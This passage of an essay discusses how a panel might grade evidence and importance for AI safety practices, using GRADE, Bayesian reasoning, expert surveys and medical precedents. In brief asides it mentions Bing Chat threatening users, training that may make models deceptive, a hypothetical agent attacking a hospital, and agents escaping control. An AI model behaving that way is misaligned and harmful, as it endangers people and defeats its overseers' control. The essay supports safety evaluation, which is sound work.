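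### Published scales and checklists

Maghool and Ceravolo use two scales, while the illustration above uses one. Their scale for internal validity (whether a study has correctly identified the cause of a behaviour) runs from I1 to I4. I1 is a single metric on a dataset, I3 includes formal proofs, and I4 combines several methods, including tests of cause and effect. Their scale for external validity (whether the finding holds elsewhere) runs from E1 to E5. E1 is for simulations, E2 for benchmarks, E3 for realistic trials, and E5 for continuous monitoring in real use.

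Rating internal and external validity separately shows a trade-off that a combined rating would hide. Maghool and Ceravolo rate studies with control groups I4 for internal validity but only E1 to E2 for external validity, because the setting is artificial. They rate studies that follow a system over time I2 for internal validity, but consider them very strong evidence about the real world.

But they assign levels to methods, and studies that use the same method can vary a lot in quality. A careless experiment with a control group would still get I4. A randomised test on a company's real users would get E1 or E2 even though it took place in ordinary use. They call the hierarchy a first attempt, and it has inconsistencies, such as a reference to a level I5 that isn't on the scale.

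Lee and colleagues don't rank evidence at all. They studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and sorted the evidence into seven types:

- tests and user studies
- comparisons with people or other systems
- mathematical models of risk
- expert judgement
- formal proofs
- records from real use
- studies of how a model works internally.

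One group of researchers asks whether evidence is independent, recent, reproducible and representative, and whether it covers enough situations. Most types of evidence also have their own criteria, such as whether a comparison was fair or whether a risk model's assumptions are stated. They reviewed 112 studies and found that authors stated such criteria inconsistently, and that at most 10% of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring after release.

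Not ranking the types is reasonable because a proof and a year of incident records are evidence about different questions. A panel could also use the five criteria almost unchanged as a checklist for each study, but a checklist doesn't show whether the evidence is good enough. If two practices each met three of the five criteria, a developer with money for only one still wouldn't know which has better support.

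In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) starts from the claim and asks what evidence would entitle someone to make it. The resulting ladder runs from L0 to L6. Li designed it for scientific discoveries made with AI, so the right-hand column below adapts it to a hypothetical filter.

| Level | Evidence Li requires | What this might mean for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A plausible idea that fits the literature | Engineers explain why it should work |
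| L1 | Computational tests against baselines | It beats a simpler filter on recorded requests |
| L2 | A controlled experiment | It works in a controlled test at one company |
| L3 | Independent data or an independent laboratory | Outsiders get the same result |
| L4 | Proof of cause through intervention | Harmful answers return whenever someone switches it off |
| L5 | Repetition in many contexts, with stated limits | It works on several companies' models |
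| L6 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness in use | It works every day without blocking too many legitimate requests |

Li also wants each claim to be paired with a stronger claim that is explicitly marked as unsupported by the evidence. For instance, people often repeated that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had discovered 43 new materials. Li argues that the evidence shows only that the laboratory made a set of target compounds automatically, and that calling them new requires further checks. Similarly, a safety panel could write that a filter blocked 98% of known attacks, and add that this doesn't show it would stop new ones. This would take one extra sentence per grade and probably prevent a lot of misreading.

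The ladder works less well as a grade because evidence doesn't always arrive in the order of its levels. A developer can switch a filter off and on in an afternoon, which appears to meet L4, long before any outsider has repeated the test, as L3 requires. Rating that evidence L4 would hide the missing replication. Li calls the ladder a template and expects each field to set its own requirements.

Clymer and colleagues made an earlier attempt. They rated arguments that an AI system is safe as weak, moderate or strong on three points:

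- practicality, or how soon a company could use the argument
- maximum strength, or how convincing the argument could be at its best
- scalability, or how capable a system could become before the argument stopped working.

For example, a company may argue that its model is safe because tests show it can't perform dangerous tasks. This argument got "strong" ratings for practicality and maximum strength but a "weak" rating for scalability, because a model capable enough to do half of all mental work would probably be able to do some of the dangerous tasks too. None of the rated arguments got full marks on all three criteria.

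Scalability is the most useful of the three for a grading panel, which could state the kind of model for which each rating would no longer hold. Maximum strength can mislead because it describes the best possible version of an argument. A company with hasty tests could point to the "strong" label even though nobody had judged those tests.

### Calculating a probability instead

A panel could also estimate the probability that a practice works instead of assigning a level. In the Bayesian approach, the panel starts with a probability based on what it knew before the study (the prior), then updates the prior according to how much more likely the study's result would be if the practice worked than if it didn't.

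Suppose the panel thinks that 30% of practices of a certain kind work. A study finds a benefit for 80% of practices that work and for 20% of those that don't, so a favourable result is four times likelier if the practice works. For 100 such practices, the results would look like this:

| | Practice works | Practice doesn't work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study finds a benefit | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Study finds no benefit | 6 | 56 | 62 |
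| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 38 practices with a favourable study, 24 work, so a favourable study raises the probability that a practice works from 30% to about 63%. An unfavourable study would lower it to about 10%.

The calculation is easier with odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The panel multiplies this by 4 for the first study and gets 1.71, or a probability of 63%. If a second study of the same quality also finds a benefit, and its errors are independent of the first's, the panel multiplies by 4 again and reaches 87%.

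But the second study often shares a flaw with the first. Suppose both teams used a benchmark that the developer had trained its model on. Once the first study has found a benefit, the second will probably find one too, whether or not the practice works. If that second result is only 1.2 times as likely if the practice works as if it doesn't, the probability that the practice works rises only from 63% to 67%. Ten more studies on the same benchmark would look impressive but might add almost no evidence.

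By the same arithmetic, selective publication weakens the evidence. If a company can run the first study three times and publish the best result, it will get at least one favourable study 99% of the time if the practice works and 49% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable published study is then only about twice as likely if the practice works. It raises the probability that the practice works to 47%, compared with 63% for a single study published whatever its result.

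Probabilities also reflect accumulating weak evidence better than the four levels do. Three independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the practice works as if it doesn't, would raise the probability that it works from 30% to 77%. On the four-level scale, three pieces of "very low" evidence would leave the practice at "very low".

A long causal pathway can also make the overall evidence weaker than the evidence for any single step. Clymer and colleagues mention that developers can give each claim in a safety case a probability and combine them into an overall estimate of risk. If a practice depends on five steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five hold is only 33%. A panel that took the lowest rating among the steps might rate the whole pathway "moderate", which would be far too high.

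The main objection is that the panel usually has to guess the inputs. Nobody has counted how many AI safety practices work, so the 30% is a judgement. The claim that a study is four times as likely to find a benefit if the practice works as if it doesn't is also a judgement. Given the same study, a panel member who started at 10% would end at 31%, and one who started at 50% would end at 80%. A published figure of 63% hides that disagreement and looks more precise than the word "moderate", even if the same people produced both.

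For now, a panel should probably publish levels and use the calculation privately to check whether it has treated two studies with the same flaw as independent evidence. If it publishes a probability, it should also publish the prior and the multiplier for each study, so that readers who disagree with the 30% can substitute their own number.

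## Rating how important a practice is

After a panel rates the evidence for a practice, it has to rate the practice's importance. For the importance rating, members should assume that the practice works as claimed, even if they doubt it. Otherwise the same doubt will lower both ratings.

Suppose a practice would prevent ten deaths a year if it worked, and a panel member thinks there is a 30% chance that it works. The member might multiply the two and rate the practice's importance as three deaths prevented a year. A developer who sees that figure beside a weak evidence rating will probably discount it again, to about one death, and drop the practice. If the member had recorded ten, the developer would have seen that the practice was worth testing.

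"Works as claimed" means that a practice has the effect claimed for it, even if that effect is partial. If the claim is that a filter halves the share of dangerous requests a model answers, the panel should assume a reduction of half. If members imagined a perfect version of each practice instead, all practices aimed at the same route to harm would look equally important.

The claim also determines which rating each doubt affects. Doubt about whether the filter halves the share of answered requests affects the evidence rating. The claim doesn't cover attacks, so doubt about how many of those answers would lead to an attack affects the importance rating.

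### Calculating the harm prevented

The most direct method is to multiply three numbers:

Harm prevented = expected harm without the practice × share of that harm that comes through the route the practice addresses × fraction of that share the practice removes

In a hypothetical case, misuse of a model is expected to cause ten deaths a year, 40% of them through people asking the public chatbot for help and the rest through stolen copies of the model. A filter on the chatbot that halved the deaths caused through it would prevent two deaths a year (10 × 0.4 × 0.5).

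The figure of ten is the least reliable of the three numbers, because there is no long record of such deaths. The filter prevents 0.2 deaths a year if the true figure is one, and 20 if it is 100.

An error that large is realistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. On average, the experts saw a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities in AI systems would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continued. The confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only how much the average might change with a different group of experts, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as expert beliefs, and say they broadly match those from forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten.

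Importance bands should therefore be wide. In this illustrative scale, the upper limit of each middle band is ten times its lower limit:

| Importance | Expected deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|
| Very high | 100 or more |
| High | 10 to 100 |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 |
| Low | Under 1 |

The best estimate for the filter is two deaths, which puts it in the "moderate" band, but the range of 0.2 to 20 extends from "low" to "high". The panel should print both the band and the range.

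Comparisons between practices that address the same danger are much more reliable. Suppose a second practice halves the deaths from a route that accounts for 10% of the total. It would prevent 0.5 deaths a year if the baseline is 10, and 5 if it is 100. The filter is four times as important in both cases, because the same uncertain baseline applies to both practices. A panel can therefore be fairly confident about which practice does more against misuse, even if it has little idea whether misuse matters more than, say, an AI system escaping its developer's control.

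An expected number of deaths also doesn't distinguish steady losses from rare disasters. Ten expected deaths a year could mean that about ten people die every year, or that each year has a one in 100,000 chance of an event that kills a million. Some panel members will think the second case is worse, since a society may not recover from a large enough disaster. They should state that view rather than raise their estimate to reflect it.

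### Safer design before guards and warnings

When a panel can't estimate these numbers at all, it can borrow a rough ranking from safety engineering. Engineers prefer to remove a danger by design. If they can't, they guard against it, and they rely on warnings only as a last resort. For example, a factory could replace a toxic solvent with a harmless one, install an extractor fan or put up a sign. Replacing the solvent is the most reliable option because a fan can break and workers can ignore a sign.

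*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adapts this hierarchy to AI by sorting measures according to where they act. The examples below are ordered from the level closest to safer design to the level closest to warnings.

| Level | Example | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Removing dangerous text before training | Filters make mistakes, and what counts as harmful depends on context |
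| Model | Training a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge | Attackers can bring the knowledge back with prompts or further training |
| System | Monitoring requests and answers | Users change their behaviour, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it |
| Ecosystem | Publishing documentation and incident reports | Other organisations may not act on them |

The order is less reliable for AI than for solvents. *Open Problems* cites emerging evidence that filtering training data can robustly keep complex scientific and engineering knowledge out of a model, but may not prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Data filtering might therefore be the best way to stop a model from helping people with pathogens, but a poor way to stop it from producing abusive language. The paper also leaves out security, so a panel couldn't use its four levels to compare data filtering with better protection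 of model weights.

The hierarchy also ranks measures by how dependably they work, which is different from how much harm they address. A design change that reliably stops a chatbot from telling rude jokes is less important than a filter that sometimes fails to block help with pathogens. The panel should use the hierarchy only to choose between practices aimed at the same harm. If the panel lowers a filter's importance rating because attackers can get around it, it shouldn't lower the evidence rating for the same reason.

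### What expert surveys have found

Researchers can also survey specialists to rate importance directly, but these surveys have mostly produced long lists of good ideas. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists in spring 2023 to judge 50 practices for companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The 51 who replied rated how far they agreed that companies should adopt each practice.

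On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices, including outside audits and red teaming, each had 98% agreement. The least popular practice, notifying other companies before releasing a powerful model, still scored 0.4 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents also suggested another 50 practices.

A company that can afford only five practices learns little from these ratings. The survey asked whether companies "should" adopt each practice, and a cheap practice that prevents a small harm deserves full agreement, as does an expensive one that prevents a disaster. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording also raised agreement. They reasonably saw the consensus as a useful foundation for more detailed standards, but it isn't a list of priorities. Respondents also worked fast, taking a median of 11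 minutes to give about 45 ratings each, or roughly one every 15 seconds.

The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues came closer to measuring importance. They asked 303 experts, 76 of whom completed the survey, whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including attacks on critical infrastructure and discrimination. They told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This removes doubts about poor execution, but an expert could still doubt that a well-run audit would find the dangers that matter.

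Agreement was high again. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts thought that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits.

One explanation is that the list contained few bad ideas. Uuk and colleagues chose measures partly because experts had recommended them before or because they had a plausible link to lower risk. Experts may also favor practices they already know. Testing and auditing was the most common kind of advice in the 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues scanned for mitigations in 2025, appearing in 12 of them. Audits may deserve their popularity, but ratings from experts who have read the same documents for years aren't independent evidence of that. A panel could test its raters by adding a few practices that would obviously prevent hardly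 any harm. If those also scored well, the other high scores would be weak evidence that a practice is important.

Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert for the best combination of ten measures, which separated the measures a little better. Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits. The eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities each appeared in more than 40% of the combinations. But if the experts had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each would have appeared in about 37%, so a measure that only just passed 40% doesn't stand out the way audits do.

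*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) used a better definition of importance. It asked experts whether solving the problems in a research area, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. Experts separately rated whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress, which revealed differences that a single rating would have hidden. For example, controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for likely progress.

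But the survey covered 105 research areas and only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, so each area got about five assessments. The top area, forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, got a perfect 5 for importance from three people. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth in the overall ranking. The experts also chose which areas to rate based on their expertise, which may have raised the importance scores, since people rarely specialize in problems they consider trivial.

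The 272 experts in the 2026 survey rated risks, so their answers can help with the baseline in the calculation but can't rank practices. On a five-point severity scale, the five most severe risks were nearly tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49. Asking the same experts for the probability of catastrophe showed much larger differences, from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

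### A warning from security advice

Computer security experts have had longer to set priorities but haven't managed it either. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) collected 374 pieces of advice for ordinary computer users and had 41 professionals rate them. The professionals judged 89% of the advice effective and placed 118 pieces among the top five things they would tell a user to do.

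The total of 118 doesn't prove that any one expert had too many priorities. The professionals rated advice in batches of ten, so they couldn't compare each piece with the whole list. Even with the whole list, 41 people naming five pieces each could have named up to 205 different ones. Users still face much the same problem, because they hear from many experts and can't follow 118 pieces of advice.

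Asking experts how much a practice helps was again more informative than asking whether it helps. Every expert who rated "encrypt your hard drive" and "use a password manager" thought they would help, but the median estimate of risk reduction was 5% for encrypting a hard drive and 50% for using a password manager.

Some expert opinion was also out of date. US government guidelines already recommended changing passwords only after a breach, but every expert who rated that advice called it harmful.

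Redmiles and colleagues blame the overload partly on how hard it is to prove that any piece of security advice is useless. They want researchers to measure how often people who follow different advice get hacked, and advisers to cut their lists to the few most effective and practical steps. An AI safety panel can shorten its list now, but measuring how often people are harmed will work only for common harms such as fraud.

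### Making experts choose

Better questions can get more information from the same experts. The table shows how one expert might answer three questions about the same four practices. The answers are invented.

| Practice | Should developers adopt it? | Rank by harm prevented | Share of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Strongly agree | 1 | 60 |
| Outside testing before release | Strongly agree | 2 | 25 |
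| A misuse filter | Strongly agree | 3 | 12 |
| Watermarking images | Agree | 4 | 3 |

The ratings in the agreement column barely differ between practices. Forced ranking puts the practices in order, but a reader can't tell whether the first is slightly better than the second or ten times better. If each expert instead divides 100 points among the practices, giving more to one means giving less to another, and the points also show the size of the gaps. The panel must explain that points stand for harm prevented, or some experts will give the most points to whatever needs the most money.

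Ranking and budgets both work badly on long lists, because nobody can keep 50 practices in mind at once. In paired comparison, experts avoid this problem by judging which of two practices would prevent more harm. A list of 27 practices makes 351 pairs, which 12 experts could cover once by answering about 30 questions each. The 831 mitigations in the MIT database would make 344,865 pairs, so a panel would have to merge or group the mitigations first.

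The panel can turn the answers into scores by assuming that a practice's chance of winning a comparison equals its own score divided by the sum of both scores. If experts prefer weight security to watermarking in 15 of 20 comparisons, weight security gets three times the score. But the scores measure how consistently experts prefer one practice, not how much more harm it prevents. Weight security would win all 20 comparisons even if every expert thought it was only slightly better.

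None of these methods shows whether the experts are right. Delphi rounds help clear up misunderstandings, because experts see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues used three rounds in the 2026 survey, hoping to separate real disagreement from confusion over definitions. However, experts who all start with the same mistaken belief will probably still hold it after three rounds.

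Calibration questions test how well experts judge their own certainty. Before the first round, the panel asks about facts it can check, such as how many of 500 recorded attacks got past a particular filter. Experts answer each question with a range that they are 90% sure contains the true number, so about nine out of ten ranges should contain it. If only four do, the expert is overconfident, and the panel can ask for wider ranges or give that expert's estimates less weight. Ten questions is a small sample, so the panel should react only to large shortfalls. An expert who estimates filter results well may still estimate catastrophes badly, and nobody can check those estimates in the same way.

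For most practices, a panel of experts could estimate the three numbers in the calculation over two or three Delphi rounds, then divide 100 points among practices that address the same danger. If the two results conflict, the experts should discuss why. Someone may have left out a route to harm or given points to a practice just because it is popular.

### Practices that depend on one another

The calculation treats each practice as if it acted alone, but the effects of many practices depend on which others are in place. Suppose outside testing prevents no deaths at a company where nobody can delay a release. At a company with a safety officer who has that power, the officer prevents one death a year without outside testing and six with it, so adding testing prevents five. An average of zero and five would mislead both companies, so the panel should publish both figures and state when each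 applies.

Adding the importance ratings of two practices can overstate their combined effect, because both may prevent some of the same harms. In the invented case above, four deaths a year came through the chatbot, and one filter prevented two of them. Suppose a second filter would also prevent two deaths on its own. If it stops half of the attacks that get past the first filter, it prevents one more death, for a total of three. If it misses exactly the same attacks as the first filter, it prevents no more deaths, and the total stays at two. Adding the two ratings would give a total of four in either case.

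Uuk and colleagues found hints of both effects when they compared the experts' combinations with their ratings of individual measures. Banning high-stakes uses of a model ranked higher in the combinations than when rated separately, while giving outside researchers access ranked lower. They caution that the survey was complex and that some of these shifts may come from inconsistent answers.

Uuk and colleagues describe the ban as requiring companies to check who their customers are, so it seems inconsistent that customer checks scored fairly low, both separately and in combinations. A company that used the scores to choose its practices might adopt the ban and skip the checks needed to enforce it. A panel can prevent this by listing, next to each rating, the other practices it assumed were in place.

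### Disagreement over which harms count

Experts can agree on what a practice does and still disagree on its importance, because they care about different harms. They also disagree on how to weigh deaths against financial losses. The 2026 survey put a million deaths and $100 billion in losses at the same level of severity, equivalent to $100,000 per death. O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion works out at $100 million per death, a thousand times as much. Neither team meant to put a price on a life, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds might not be equivalent. But a panel using one definition could rank a practice that prevents fraud far higher than a panel using the other.

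Some harms don't fit on such scales. Saeri and colleagues included the welfare of AI systems among their 24 risks, but their severity scale covered only harms to people and human institutions. Experts struggled to apply it to AI welfare, so the team left that risk out of the main charts.

*Open Problems* describes weighted sums as one way to combine different kinds of risk, and warns that combining them loses information. The choice of weights can also decide which practice ranks higher. Suppose practice A scores 8 out of 10 against biological attacks and 1 against discrimination, while practice B scores 3 and 7. With equal weights, B wins by 5 to 4.5. If biological attacks count for 70% of the total, A wins by 5.9 to 4.2.

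A panel should publish a separate importance rating for each risk and let readers apply their own weights. If its members split over the size of a single risk, it should publish a rating for each view and let readers weigh those too. If half the members expect 0.1 deaths a year and half expect 1,000, a figure in the middle would match no member's estimate.

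## What to recommend when research is scarce

A panel that follows the steps so far will often rate a practice "high" for importance and "very low" for strength of evidence. Many AI safety practices guard against disasters that have never happened, so nobody can count how many a practice prevents.

Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose a certain kind of AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a practice would halve that chance. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 90% without the practice and 95% with it, so ten such years provide almost no evidence about whether the practice works. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead people to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch, in 1986, killed the crew.

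The shortage is worse for some risks than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust. For risks that depend on future abilities, researchers have only modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

A lack of studies is not evidence that a practice has no effect. Suppose a developer tests a filter on a random half of 100,000 accounts, and the confidence interval for the change in dangerous answers runs from 3% fewer to 3% more. This is good evidence that the filter has very little effect, and the developer should stop paying for it. If the test had covered only 40 accounts, the interval might have run from 70% fewer to 80% more. The developer would then know little more than if it had run no test, and would have to decide on other grounds.

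### Should policy wait for evidence?

Governments have the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report could leave the choice between these risks open because it makes no policy recommendations, but a grading panel has to choose.

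Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence before governments act. Casper and colleagues, who criticize this position, quote several of them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, he asked for risk management "rooted in science and fact". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. Martin Casado, an investor, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand how much more risk AI poses than ordinary computer systems.

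Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, not for every policy. This is sensible because a law that forces every developer to adopt an expensive practice is hard to repeal, and it takes money and staff away from practices that might work better. If the practice is useless, the public may also feel safer than it is.

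Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence leads policymakers to neglect risks that are hard to study or that companies would rather not discuss. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. If companies hold most of the evidence, or avoid creating it, a government could wait years and learn very little.

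Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns against regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. These examples show that people can use a demand for evidence to delay regulation, but not that the demand is always unreasonable. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is thin. Casper and colleagues also found that *A Path* didn't disclose five of its authors' ties to companies. They were right to object, but the article's argument has to be judged separately from those ties.

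The best point in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" is that some rules produce evidence. The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help regulators find out what the risks are. The paper lists 15 goals for such rules, including registering powerful models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. If regulators set the threshold for registration badly, the main harm is that a few companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

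Some items on the list are more demanding, such as outside risk assessments, which take skilled people who could be doing other safety work. Casper and colleagues answer that such requirements are generally much less burdensome than substantive rules, and that leading developers have already promised to do some of this work. That is probably true of the largest companies, but less so of a developer with 20 staff.

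The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though they didn't say what regulators should do about either. A panel can accept both arguments by asking for more evidence when a practice is expensive or hard to reverse, and less when it is cheap and people would learn something from it.

### The same dispute in hospitals

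Doctors had a similar argument about hospital safety. In 2001, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues reviewed 79 hospital safety practices in *Making Health Care Safer*, a report for a US government agency. They gave 11 practices their highest rating for evidence, including preventing blood clots in patients at risk and using full sterile barriers when inserting a catheter into a large vein. Most of the 11 were clinical treatments or procedures, which are the easiest practices to test in a trial.

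Lucian Leape, Donald Berwick and David Bates objected in the medical journal JAMA in 2002 that the ranking undervalued changes to how hospitals work, such as having doctors order drugs by computer. They argued that aviation and anaesthesia had become far safer through many sensible changes that nobody had tested in trials. Shojania and colleagues replied in the same issue that plausible safety measures can fail or do harm, and that hospitals with limited money need to know which ones work.

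Later research raised problems for both sides. One of the 11 top-rated practices was giving certain patients beta blockers, a type of heart drug, around the time of surgery. In 2008, a trial of more than 8,000 patients found that a beta blocker prevented heart attacks but increased strokes and deaths. A children's hospital in Pittsburgh reported in 2005 that after it introduced computerised ordering, deaths rose among children transferred there. Other hospitals had better results, so the problem may have been how this hospital introduced the system.

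An AI safety panel that ranked practices by evidence alone would make the mistake Leape and his co-authors described. Filters would rank high because they are easy to test, and giving someone clear authority to stop a release would rank low. But the comparison with anaesthesia is less reassuring for AI, because anaesthetists could count deaths and would eventually have noticed if their untested changes weren't helping. AI developers have no such check for catastrophes.

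### Claims that no observation can refute

If a panel accepts practices because they sound sensible, it may never find a reason to drop one. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why this happens in computer security. Suppose an expert says that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. To refute this, someone would have to find a shorter password that is secure, but nobody can observe that a password is secure, only that no one has broken it yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the expert, because someone might guess the password tomorrow.

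One successful attack can refute an expert's claim that a measure is enough to keep attackers out. New attacks therefore keep adding to the list of recommended measures, while no observation ever removes one, so the list can eventually become impossible to follow. Herley cites a calculation that a person using a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

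Saying that a measure "improves" security, instead of calling it necessary, doesn't solve the problem if its supporters can explain away every disappointing result. Herley gives three explanations they could use:

- The measure is a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks.
- Attackers haven't tried that route yet because another one is cheaper.
- The attack is too rare. If it affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to see a difference.

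These explanations are hard to argue with because each may be correct. Herley proposes that supporters say in advance under what conditions the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and no difference appears, the claim is false.

An AI safety panel can often create the conditions needed to test a recommendation. For example, a company might never need its emergency procedure for shutting down an out-of-control AI agent, so years without an accident wouldn't show that the procedure works. But the company could run surprise drills in which some teams have the procedure and others don't. If both groups take 40 minutes to cut off a simulated agent, that would be evidence against the claim that the procedure speeds up shutdown. The panel should treat the result as indirect evidence because a drill isn't a real emergency, but it is still a test that the procedure could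 fail.

Herley's argument shows why the panel should write down, next to each recommendation with weak evidence, what result would persuade it to withdraw the advice. The argument doesn't show that untested measures are useless. Lifeboats, for example, were a good idea before anyone had compared sinkings with and without them.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE normally allows only a conditional recommendation when the evidence is weak. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that this is because a panel unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms can rarely be confident that the benefits outweigh the harms. The GRADE Working Group lists five exceptions. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later research proved it wrong. The AI examples below are invented.

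| Situation | Medical example | What an AI equivalent might be |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment may help in a life-threatening emergency | Do give vitamin K or plasma to a patient on warfarin who is bleeding in the brain | Do cut an agent's internet access while it is attacking a hospital |
| The benefit is doubtful, but the harm or high cost is certain | Don't scan healthy people from head to toe for cancer | Don't use a filter that might stop a few criminals and is known to block a third of medical questions |
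| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly less harmful | Do treat an early stomach lymphoma by clearing the infection first, not with radiation or surgery | Do choose the filter known to block fewer legitimate questions |
| Two options work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Don't give ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in pregnancy | Don't use a training method that may make models deceptive when another works as well |
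| The benefit is modest, and there may be a catastrophic harm | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Don't let an agent order DNA without supervision to save staff an hour a day |

Three of the five exceptions cover advice against something, and another covers advice to choose the less harmful option. Only the first supports adding a measure whose benefit is doubtful. AI safety panels will be tempted to use that exception very often, since almost any practice meant to prevent a catastrophe could count as life-saving.

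Medical panels can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence when a patient's life is in danger. AI safety panels should resist applying this exception broadly, because the danger from a future AI system is itself uncertain, whereas doctors know that a patient who is bleeding in the brain is in danger now. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for software that guideline writers use, also assumes that side effects are tolerable and the extra cost is small. A panel could reasonably apply the exception to a cheap measure during an actual incident, but not to a ten-year programme that costs a billion dollars.

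Medical panels often break the rule. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined the WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that graded both evidence and recommendations. Of 289 strong recommendations, 160 had evidence that the panels themselves rated low or very low. Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, then checked whether those 160 had a good excuse:

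| What the reviewers concluded | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| It fitted one of the five exceptions | 25 |
| The evidence was better than the panel had said | 33 |
| It was a good practice statement, which needs no grade | 29 |
| It should have been conditional | 73 |

The exceptions are flexible enough that other audits have had very different results. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations in Irish national guidelines had weak evidence or no studies. The reviewers could fit about 70% of the ones with weak evidence into an exception, compared with 16% at the WHO. Half of the Irish guidelines covered emergencies, which explains some of the difference. But none of the Irish panels had mentioned the exceptions, so the reviewers had to decide afterwards which ones applied. When an AI safety panel makes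 a strong recommendation on weak evidence, it should name the exception it is using and explain why it applies.

According to Chong and colleagues, panels may overstate their advice because members are sure that a treatment works despite weak evidence, want to satisfy a health ministry, or fear that people will ignore conditional advice. That fear is justified, since the WHO's strong recommendations have been adopted more often than its conditional ones. But if a panel calls everything strong, readers can't tell which advice is well supported.

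### Good practice statements

Under GRADE, a panel can issue advice as an ungraded good practice statement when the advice is so obvious that grading it would be pointless. In AI safety, "Record which version of the model you tested" would qualify, because nobody would seriously defend testing a model without knowing which version it was. "Hire outside testers" would need a grade, because a reasonable person could ask whether outside testers find more problems than the company's own staff.

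GRADE has five criteria for good practice statements. The advice must be clear and actionable, people must need to hear it, and following it must do much more good than harm. Collecting the evidence must be a poor use of the panel's time, and the panel must explain how the indirect evidence supports the advice. In *Which actionable statements qualify as good practice statements in Covid-19 guidelines?*, Dewidar, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) identified 2,375 pieces of advice that looked like good practice statements. Only 173 explicitly met all five criteria, and guideline writers had labelled 27 of the 2,375 as good practice statements.

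Panels can easily abuse the "good practice statement" label. Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, describes panels that search for evidence, find too little to support the strong recommendation they wanted, and issue a good practice statement instead. She argues that panels should never do this. An AI safety panel can prevent it if, before searching for studies, it decides which advice needs no grade and publishes that list with the protocol.

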